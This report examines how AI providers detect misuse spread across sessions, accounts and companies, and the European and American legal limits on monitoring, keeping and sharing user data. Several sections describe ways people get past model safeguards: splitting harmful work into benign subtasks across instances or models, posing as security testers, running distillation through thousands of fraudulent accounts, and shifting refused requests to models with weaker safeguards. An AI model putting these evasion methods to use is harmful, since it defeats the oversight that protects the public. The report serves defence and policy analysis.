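# Detecting coordinated misuse of AI models while protecting user privacy

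## Misuse spread across accounts and firms, and the privacy limits on finding it

In misuse monitoring, AI providers check how people use a model after its release so they can find and stop harmful use. Providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that run models and serve them to the public or to other businesses. Much of this monitoring concerns single conversations, where someone asks for help with a fraud or a weapon and the model refuses or a filter blocks the reply. Coordinated misuse is harder to catch because one actor or group divides a harmful project among several sessions, accounts or providers. Each piece looks like ordinary work, so only someone who can see the pieces together will recognise the project.

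To find misuse spread across accounts and firms, a provider has to keep records. These may be content (what users and models write) or at least metadata (such as times, payment details and network addresses). The provider also has to link accounts that may turn out to belong to unrelated people, and sometimes has to tell another company what it found. Most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong, and some owe confidentiality to clients or patients. Providers acknowledge this conflict between detection and privacy. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that analysing each exchange separately and then discarding it cannot catch misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some serious risks appear only across interactions, and adds that compulsory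 retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations.

### From automated check to disclosure

Monitoring begins with software that scores prompts and replies using classifiers, which are models trained to recognise one kind of content, such as malware or dangerous biology. Other tools search metadata instead of text for odd patterns, such as hundreds of new accounts that share a payment method. A high score can block a reply immediately. It can also raise a flag, an automated signal that a conversation, an account or a group of accounts may be involved in misuse. A human reviewer then examines the flagged material and either clears the user or confirms the misuse. If misuse is confirmed, enforcement follows, and the provider may demand proof of identity, ban the account, or ban every account it can connect to the same actor. The last step, taken only in some cases, is disclosure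 to a victim, another AI company, a cloud host or the authorities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Reviewers opened an investigation after noticing that the applicants seemed to be civilians while a military institute was to do the research. Starting from that one document, they found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell access, and that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind them, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments, but the operator was back within days.

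Investigators also look for misuse on their own initiative. Anthropic says its automated safeguards and threat intelligence team together identified 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The review of flagged activity is changing for some business customers. Under Anthropic's planned enterprise arrangement, the customer's own staff review the flags. Under OpenAI's, OpenAI's staff learn only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

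### One conversation, many sessions

A monitor can recognise more misuse when it can compare more activity. Misuse occurs at four scales: within one conversation, across many sessions, across many accounts at one provider, and across many providers.

A check on one conversation can use its full text and works well against requests that are harmful on their face, but it has no access to the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused outright malicious requests, and that the hackers it banned had mostly asked for things that were innocuous by themselves, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and judges it by patterns of behaviour over time. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which malware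 sends a fixed prompt to Google's Gemini model and runs the code that comes back. The report acknowledges that without the malware around it, the prompt would be unlikely to be considered malicious. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to buy European-made equipment through third countries. Requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches are routine for any purchasing department. The manager's own briefings to a director revealed the purpose, because they described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

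Comparing sessions shows how activity develops over time. OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who had worked on the same code across conversations, which looked like continuing development rather than a student's occasional test. A provider that deletes each exchange after answering can't make this comparison, which is the reason Anthropic gives for introducing 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model.

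Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case at this scale. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into computer networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it.

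The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude, and each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, which was believable within individual exchanges but not over time. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the organisations affected. This kind of detection comes late because a pattern has to form before anyone can notice it, and the group went unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign. Anthropic notes that it could observe only the group's use of Claude, so its account doesn't cover anything the group did with other models.

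### Many accounts

An actor who expects a provider to compare sessions can spread them across several accounts. OpenAI described a cluster of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow time windows. Each account kept to one subject, such as browser extensions or server configuration, and on its own looked like the account of a programmer with a speciality. The cluster's overlap with a security company's published research on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions suggested misuse.

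The largest known cases concern distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Copying a rival's model this way, without permission, takes a vast number of exchanges and therefore many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt asking the model to act as a rigorous data analyst would not worry a reviewer, but Anthropic noticed variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

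Anthropic linked each campaign to a laboratory mostly through metadata. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Moonshot spread its work over hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to spot, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of the attributions.

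Anthropic's September report added further campaigns, one of them far larger than the three of February.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
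| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

The rows cover different periods, so they do not show a trend, and the figures measure traffic, not how much any rival model gained from it. Anthropic is also an interested party, since distillation harms its business and its February announcement used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Its counts are still the most detailed that any provider has published. Google's comparable disclosure from the same month describes one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning. Google's systems detected it in real time.

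Several actors often use the same network of accounts, which is a weakness of linking accounts that matters a good deal for privacy. The laboratories bought access from resellers who manage fraudulent accounts in bulk. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Google reported in May 2026 that hackers now also obtain anonymous access through professional middlemen and automated registration. A provider that treats all of a reseller's customers as part of one conspiracy will be wrong about many of them, though they may all be breaking its terms of service.

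### Many providers

The concern about combining models from different companies goes back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). Earlier work had pointed out that a harmful task can be split into harmless ones, all of which a single model will perform. Jones and colleagues extended the argument to several models with different strengths. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but benign part with an easy but malicious one. A leading model is capable of the difficult part and will do it because it is benign, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do the malicious part.

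In the formal version, the adversary has a set of models and a test *r*, where *r*(*o*) = 1 if output *o* is the harmful result the adversary wants and 0 otherwise. At each turn, the adversary looks at all the outputs so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives a new output. The adversary succeeds if an output passes the test within *N* turns. With one model in the set, this is ordinary misuse. A larger set helps only if the models complement each other and the adversary could not do the work unaided.

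In one experiment, the researchers assembled 100 programming problems, each with three possible security flaws, and asked for working code that contained a chosen flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. Llama 2 70B, an openly available model, succeeded 2.0% of the time from a single prompt and 3.3% when it worked through the task alone in two steps. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, almost always refused and scored zero. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time, the largest gain of any pairing. Mistral 7B, another open model, rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which models an adversary pairs. The exact figures call for some caution because the problems were synthetic and the judge was automated, and the models are long out of date. The central point still holds because it does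 not depend on any safeguard failing. The stronger model never produced anything harmful, and a monitor reading its conversations would have found secure, competent code.

Later research, such as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which builds on work by Jones and colleagues, among others, took up the problem from the defender's side. The pattern also appeared in practice. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a covert influence operation, probably Russian, had used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model, and that a group of Chinese-language accounts had drafted phishing emails and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarized this as planning with ChatGPT and execution with other models. OpenAI was more cautious, saying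 it could not confirm whether the phishing group went ahead with the automation, or with which model, which is a typical limit on what one provider can know about a project that continues elsewhere.

In the same report, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before, under the name "A2Z". OpenAI's staff made the connection by comparing Anthropic's published report with their own files, and OpenAI credited the report's detail and timeliness. Security firms can also supply missing evidence. In the phishing case, one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had delivered malware to hotel guests over WiFi, a method that Microsoft's threat analysts described in their own report that July.

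Some actors have exposed their operations by asking ChatGPT to edit their work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. Two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff and experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, a claim OpenAI could not confirm. Its investigators did find the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, in posts that hardly anyone had viewed. Accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also revealed how they operated when they gave ChatGPT their work reports to edit. After one company refuses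 to help, a project can thus move elsewhere, and that company may never learn that it continued unless someone involved is careless.

By 2026 Anthropic was describing operations that used different companies' models for different tasks. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the supposed members were personas played by Claude. Over two weeks in April, about 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. A small model from another company suggested replies to the paid human workers who worked alongside the personas, and an image model made the pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and a conversation by itself showed neither the deception nor how the studio made money. In its distillation work, Zhipu collected answers about hacking problems from another American company's model and had Claude grade them.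 According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, then chose these two models because they judged the safeguards weaker. Google found a Chinese group, which it calls Temp.HEX, using Gemini "and other AI tools" to compile files on individuals in Pakistan and on separatist organisations.

Nobody can estimate from these cases how common such misuse is. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel cases, and every provider can report only what it caught. Operators who keep their work reports to themselves and register each account with different details are presumably under-represented.

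### What privacy protects here

Confidentiality is the first obstacle to keeping and comparing all user data, which would be the obvious way to find this misuse. Anthropic's business customers told it that their staff handle privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, and that rules govern who may see them. OpenAI lists health data and confidential business plans among the material its customers entrust to it. Some of the private information belongs to people who never signed up with an AI company. Users of the fake dating apps told the personas about serious illness and acute distress, believing that a person was listening. An investigator would have to read some of these private conversations to prove the fraud.

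Business secrets reach providers by equally indirect routes. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude while letting them think that its own Kimi model was answering. One customer, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, sent internal code and working credentials with no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive them. Anthropic learned of this by investigating misuse, and then described it publicly without names. The investigation was legitimate by most standards, but it still exposed confidential material to an American company's staff.

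People also have an interest in not being suspected without cause. A false positive, meaning a flag on someone who did nothing wrong, can lead to a reviewer reading their private text, the loss of their account, or a report to the authorities. The risk is highest where harmful and harmless work look alike. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the biologists in its published cases because it did not assert that they intended harm and because identifying them could hurt them. Monitoring can also do harm even if reviewers never make a mistake, because users may stop asking unusual questions if they know that such questions could get them investigated.

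The remaining privacy interest is in how data is reused. Users send text to get answers, but providers that monitor for misuse also treat that text as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission, but the data could be reused in other ways. Matching request metadata against public profiles identified Moonshot's senior staff, and the same technique would identify a journalist or dissident who had opened an account under another name. Much of users' privacy therefore depends on whether a provider that builds tools to trace people for one purpose can be kept from using them for others.

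Privacy protections also help wrongdoers, and the biology platform described above is the clearest example. It reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and responses after processing each request. Banks and law firms have good reasons to want this arrangement, but the platform used it to hide what its customers were asking.

Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. Money launderers divide their transfers among accounts and institutions so that each payment looks ordinary. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to monitor their customers and report suspicions, and some countries give banks legal ways to share information with each other. This experience is useful to AI providers, but they see a very different kind of data. Bank transactions record things customers have actually done, with an amount, a date, a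 payer and a recipient, while conversations with an AI model contain thoughts and drafts, including questions people would not ask anyone they know and plans they abandon an hour later.

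## What the law allows a provider to monitor and share

A provider looking for coordinated misuse needs to know whether the law allows it to scan what users write, keep the records, link accounts, and tell another company or the state what it found. In Europe, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all of these steps. It applies to any use of information about an identifiable person and allows that use only on one of six listed grounds. The UK has a slightly different version. The United States has no comprehensive federal data protection law, as Ishii (2024) notes in *Information Sharing with the Private Sector under Anti-Money Laundering*, only laws for particular sectors and states. American law therefore leaves a provider fairly free to examine its own records, and most of the difficulty arises when information leaves the company.

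### Scanning what users write

Consent is unlikely to work as a legal basis for misuse monitoring, since the people a provider most wants to catch would refuse. Providers instead rely mainly on "legitimate interests", which has a three-part test. First, the company must have a genuine and lawful interest, its own or someone else's. Second, the processing must be necessary, so a company that could get the same result with less data has to use less. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. This third part, called the balancing test, depends on how sensitive the data is, what people could reasonably expect, and what might happen to them as a result. The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, which helps a provider with the first part of the test but not the other two.

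OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) tells users that the company monitors "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Where no specific law requires the monitoring, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Users may object, and under the GDPR the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The notice makes monitoring foreseeable, but the company's interests must still be weighed against users' rights. On that test, a classifier that checks every message for a few severe harms is much easier to defend than a team that reads conversations at will.

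People tell chatbots about their health, religion, sexuality and political opinions. To process this data under the GDPR, a provider needs a specific exception in addition to legitimate interests. The available exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law that serves a substantial public interest, are poorly suited to general misuse monitoring. Providers scan these conversations anyway, and their legal argument for doing so is weaker than their privacy notices suggest.

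The rules are more complicated for business customers because the GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a controller's instructions. When a hospital builds a service on a provider's model, the hospital is normally the controller and the provider its processor. OpenAI's European policy accordingly excludes content that the company handles for business customers, including those who connect through its programming interface (API), and leaves it to the customer contracts. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for those purposes and needs its own legal ground. A provider that wants to scan business traffic must therefore either write the scanning into the customer's instructions or take responsibility for it as a controller. Instructions work for checking one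 customer's traffic but work poorly for comparing it with other customers' data, because no customer can give instructions about another customer's data.

In the United States, the federal laws against interception and unauthorised access both allow a provider to examine traffic to run or protect its own service. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) also expressly authorises monitoring for cybersecurity, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* explains. The main limit is the provider's own privacy promises, since the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking them as a deceptive practice.

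### Keeping the records

Under the GDPR, data minimisation limits a provider to the data it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation requires it to delete identifiable data once it no longer needs it. Neither principle sets a fixed number of days. If a provider can show that a pattern takes weeks to emerge, it has a reason to keep records for weeks, but it has to justify keeping content and metadata separately, because metadata alone may be enough for some kinds of detection.

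OpenAI promises in its policy to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties. It may keep data longer if it bans an account or specific content, and it lists factors that determine how long instead of setting a maximum period. Keeping a record of a banned account is reasonable, because otherwise the same person could register again the next day. An open-ended period is harder to justify if the ban was a mistake.

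American law sets few general limits on storage, but courts can also obtain the records a provider keeps for safety. In 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that users expected deleted chats to disappear, but the district judge upheld the order, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). The court also rejected OpenAI's privacy objection to handing over logs. The National Law Review reports that the judge distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones investigators had tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

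### Linking accounts

Linking accounts usually means using data for a new purpose. For example, a user supplies a card number to pay for a subscription, and the provider later uses it to find other accounts with the same card. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify its purposes when it collects data and may add only compatible ones later. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by listing misuse prevention from the start as a purpose for collecting account details, network addresses and device identifiers as well as content. That purpose covers finding a ring of fraudulent accounts, but it would not cover trying to identify a pseudonymous critic.

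A link between accounts can also lead to a ban, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also offer human review and a chance to contest the decision. Losing a free chatbot account may not be serious enough to count, but losing an account that a small software firm depends on probably is. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. It found the human involvement in those decisions little more than symbolic, so a reviewer who approves every cluster the software proposes would not satisfy that court.

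In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a bank then relies heavily. By the same reasoning, a provider that shares a score estimating how likely an account is to belong to a coordinated ring could be answerable for bans that other companies base on it. The UK relaxed its rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows companies to make most automated decisions that do not involve sensitive data if they inform people, let them respond and give them access to a human.

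### Telling another company

Most writing on privacy and data sharing is about government access to companies' data, and Ishii argues that exchanges between companies need closer examination. In its European policy, OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with "industry peers", among others, to detect or prevent fraud and other illegal activity, and says it receives information from security and safety partners. Even with such a notice, OpenAI or any other provider would have to apply the balancing test to each type of exchange.

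Suppose a provider in Dublin finds 300 accounts that share 12 payment cards and appear to be building a phishing operation together. It wants to send identifiers for those cards to a rival provider. It can easily establish a legitimate interest under the GDPR, because preventing fraud is one and the law also counts the interests of third parties, including the rival and the people the operation would defraud.

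Under the necessity requirement, the provider may send only what the rival needs, which is something it can match against its own payment records, a short reason and a date. The rival does not need names or conversations. The provider could replace each card number with a code that both companies calculate in the same way, which reduces the damage from a leak. But if the rival can match the code to a customer, the code is still personal data and the GDPR applies.

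The balance depends mostly on how a match might affect innocent people. A stolen card belongs to a victim, a company card may serve 50 employees, and a reseller's card may pay for unconnected customers, as in the networks that Anthropic found. The provider has a good case for sharing if it has evidence beyond the shared card, sends only the 12 identifiers and sets an expiry date. The rival must also treat a match as a reason to look more closely. The case fails if the provider sends every card that ever produced a flag, or if the rival automatically bans whoever matches. The rival would also have to inform the people affected, usually within a month, unless this would seriously impair the investigation. A transfer to the United States needs its own legal mechanism.

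Passing the balancing test may still not be enough, because the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. A card identifier labelled "phishing ring" arguably reveals an offence, though the identifier alone does not. National laws differ on how firm a suspicion must be before this rule applies, so a provider operating across the EU cannot apply one standard everywhere. UK law is clearer because the Data Protection Act 2018 treats allegations as offence data and permits their use, on conditions, to prevent or detect unlawful acts. The 2025 act also removed the balancing test for processing that is necessary to prevent or investigate crime, though a company that relies on this exemption may not fully automate a significant decision. Some banks can share such warnings under a legal provision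 written for that purpose, but AI providers have no equivalent.

#### The Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the main obstacle to sharing is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers services that let users send or receive electronic communications and services that offer the public computer storage or processing. As Colorado Lawyer explains, these services may not knowingly disclose the contents of users' communications "to any person or entity" unless an exception applies. Two exceptions could help a provider that wants to warn a competitor. The first applies when the user consents, although a court might not treat a general clause in the terms of service as consent. The second allows disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A provider could therefore more easily justify disclosing a prompt to stop an attack on its own model than to warn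 a competitor about an attack on the competitor's model.

The act lets a provider share metadata, meaning records other than content, with anyone except a government body. If the act applies, the Dublin provider's American counterpart could send the 12 card identifiers to a competitor, but not the phishing drafts that made it suspicious.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for messages between people. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) argues that it does. It draws on Pell and Salgado's *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), which proposes reforming the law and, Pfefferkorn reports, treats a prompt as the content of a communication even when no person is at the other end. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have readily treated exchanges between a browser and a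 website as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Federal investigators also cited the act when they applied for a warrant against OpenAI, though she concedes that the agent may have just copied a standard form. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 conference panel that agreed many chatbots probably fall under the act, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the act's definitions are outdated.

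One argument against coverage is that an AI company takes part in the conversation rather than just carrying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the act does not govern the state's access to records held by a party to the communication. A company looks like a party if its model writes half of the conversation.

A second argument comes from a California murder case in which the defendant wanted the victim's messages from Snap and Meta. The California Court of Appeal held in July 2024 that the companies' ability to use customers' data for their own business put them outside the act. The digital-rights group EFF urged the state's supreme court to overrule the decision, warning that it would let providers hand users' messages to any other corporation. The ruling is a doubtful precedent, but under its reasoning, the more an AI provider uses conversations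 for its own purposes, whether for training or monitoring, the weaker its users' protection against disclosure becomes.

Colorado Lawyer found no reported decision on whether the act protects a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot. A cautious provider will assume that it does, because wrongly assuming otherwise exposes it to lawsuits from its users.

#### Competition law

AI providers compete with each other, and competition authorities are suspicious when competitors exchange information about customers. A shared list of accounts can show who buys from whom and how much they spend. A joint decision about whom to serve is a larger legal risk. Under American law, competitors may generally warn each other about fraud if each then decides for itself what to do. The Supreme Court accepted such an exchange in 1925, when cement makers had shared details of contracts because builders were using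 the contracts to obtain cement they were not entitled to. In 1941 it condemned a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the guild argued that the copying was itself wrongful.

The second case is uncomfortably close to distillation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. The suspected copiers are also their competitors. Telling the other companies how to recognise a fraudulent account resembles the cement makers' exchange. An agreement among members not to sell to a named Chinese laboratory would look more like the designers' boycott, although fraud, national security or export rules might provide a justification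 that the designers lacked.

European law makes a similar distinction. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice accepted in principle a register that lenders used to check borrowers. Its conditions included that access be fair, that the register not reveal which lender had supplied the data, and that the market not be highly concentrated. That last condition would be hard to meet in the market for leading AI models.

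#### Cyber-threat sharing law

CISA 2015 removes several of these obstacles, but only for cybersecurity. The law protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or with the federal government (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). It permits this sharing notwithstanding other laws, so it can override the Stored Communications Act. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

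On 5 December 2026 the law was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally passed it for ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a later funding bill moved the deadline from 30 September to 11 December. By November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking for renewal through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also forbids the government to pressure platforms over speech. An exchange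 between AI companies would be a newcomer to this kind of sharing. Michael Daniel, who heads a threat-sharing association called the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers, although existing sharing had changed little.

The definitions cover only some AI misuse. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. PolicyRisk summarises an indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as malicious scanning, a way to defeat defences or the control of an attack. The espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code plainly qualifies as a threat, and the network addresses and prompt patterns that identify its operators would qualify as indicators. Fake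 dating profiles, covert political campaigns and biological weapons research, however dangerous, generally do not qualify because they do not attack a computer system.

Distillation is a less clear case. The definition excludes an action that *solely* violates a consumer term of service, and buying answers from a model under a false name may be little more than a breach of terms. A provider could argue that its business terms are not consumer terms, and that creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade its blocks defeats a security control. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would "absolutely" update them to include distillation attacks. Even then, CISA 2015 would not protect every exchange, since it expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

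### Telling the state

European law allows a provider to report a particular ring that has attacked its service, but gives little support to an ongoing feed of data about suspicious users. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, treat sharing information with the police to fight crime as its own legitimate interest, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A legal duty to report can justify the disclosure, as can a threat to someone's life, under the separate ground of vital interests. The GDPR's preamble also describes reporting possible crimes to the authorities as legitimate in individual cases.

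The Stored Communications Act also restricts voluntary disclosure to American authorities, and this restriction covers metadata as well as content. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) lists the main exceptions. A provider may disclose in an emergency that involves danger of death or serious physical injury. It would most naturally use this exception for a threat such as the one against a Florida sheriff's office that Anthropic reported in 2026. A provider may also disclose to protect its own rights or property. Another exception lets it give the police content that appears to concern a crime, but only if it obtained the content inadvertently. A company that was deliberately searching for misuse would have difficulty claiming that.

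The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches, binds the government but not private companies. A provider that searches its own servers for its own reasons does not violate it, and the police may examine what the provider found if they go no further than the provider did. A private search becomes a government search when the government compels it, or encourages it strongly enough to make the provider its agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules permitted but did not require railways to carry out, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

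This is one reason why federal law requires platforms to report child abuse images they discover but not to search for them. If a law ordered AI providers to scan for particular subjects, or an official gave them a list of prompts to look for, their monitoring could become a warrantless search, and courts might exclude the evidence. Police may also need a warrant to open material that a provider flagged automatically and forwarded without human review. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other appeals courts have disagreed.

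All of this assumes that users have a constitutional interest in their chats. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose that interest in information they voluntarily give to a company, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976. The Court narrowed the doctrine on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the Court held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from a company. Best Lawyers argues that the ruling undercuts the government's claim to chat records, but notes that it never mentions AI. *Chatrie* did not decide whether the same protection covers chats, though that extension seems likely because conversations reveal at least as much as location records.

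### The civil-liberties case and the providers' replies

Cheon and colleagues object that providers search everyone and then decide who is suspicious, whereas a warrant requires suspicion before the search. They argue that a company should use conversations with its AI only to produce replies, unless it can justify another use. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse if companies disclose the scope and standards. They examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed which specific facts would trigger a report to the police, or whether it would tell the user afterwards.

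Pfefferkorn is more concerned about what the authorities will do once the tools exist. In 2025, investigators who knew a suspect only by an online name obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT account behind certain prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The case, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), had nothing to do with misuse of ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn reasons that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered it. Warrants for data about everyone near a given place grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply.

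Providers reply that they cannot detect divided misuse without examining and keeping some records, and the cases of 2025 and 2026 support them. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content to a government, and it insists that demands identify the accounts concerned. Pfefferkorn regards this as important, and notes that xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas. But a warrant policy doesn't limit what a company may disclose voluntarily. OpenAI's European policy allows disclosure when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law, subject to a general promise to comply with the law. Providers have a fair reason to keep exact detection thresholds secret, since offenders would adjust to them, but that reason doesn't justify withholding general criteria for disclosure or failing to notify people once an investigation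 is over.

The table summarizes the law as of December 2026. "Certainty" means how confident a provider can be that the action is lawful if it takes reasonable care.

| Action | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan consumer chats, EU and UK | Legitimate interests | Extra rules for sensitive data | Medium |
| Scan business traffic, EU and UK | Customer's instructions, or the provider's own legitimate interests | Processor role, especially when comparing customers | Medium to low |
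| Scan chats, US | Provider's right to run and protect its service | Its own privacy promises | High |
| Keep records for a fixed period | Legitimate interests in the EU and UK; few general limits in the US | Proof of need; access by courts | Medium in the EU and UK, high in the US |
| Link accounts and ban a ring | Legitimate interests; terms of service | False links and purely automated bans | Medium in the EU and UK, high in the US |
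| Send payment identifiers to another provider | Legitimate interests, or crime prevention in the UK; Stored Communications Act's rule on metadata in the US | Offence data in the EU; competition law everywhere | Low to medium in the EU, medium in the UK and US |
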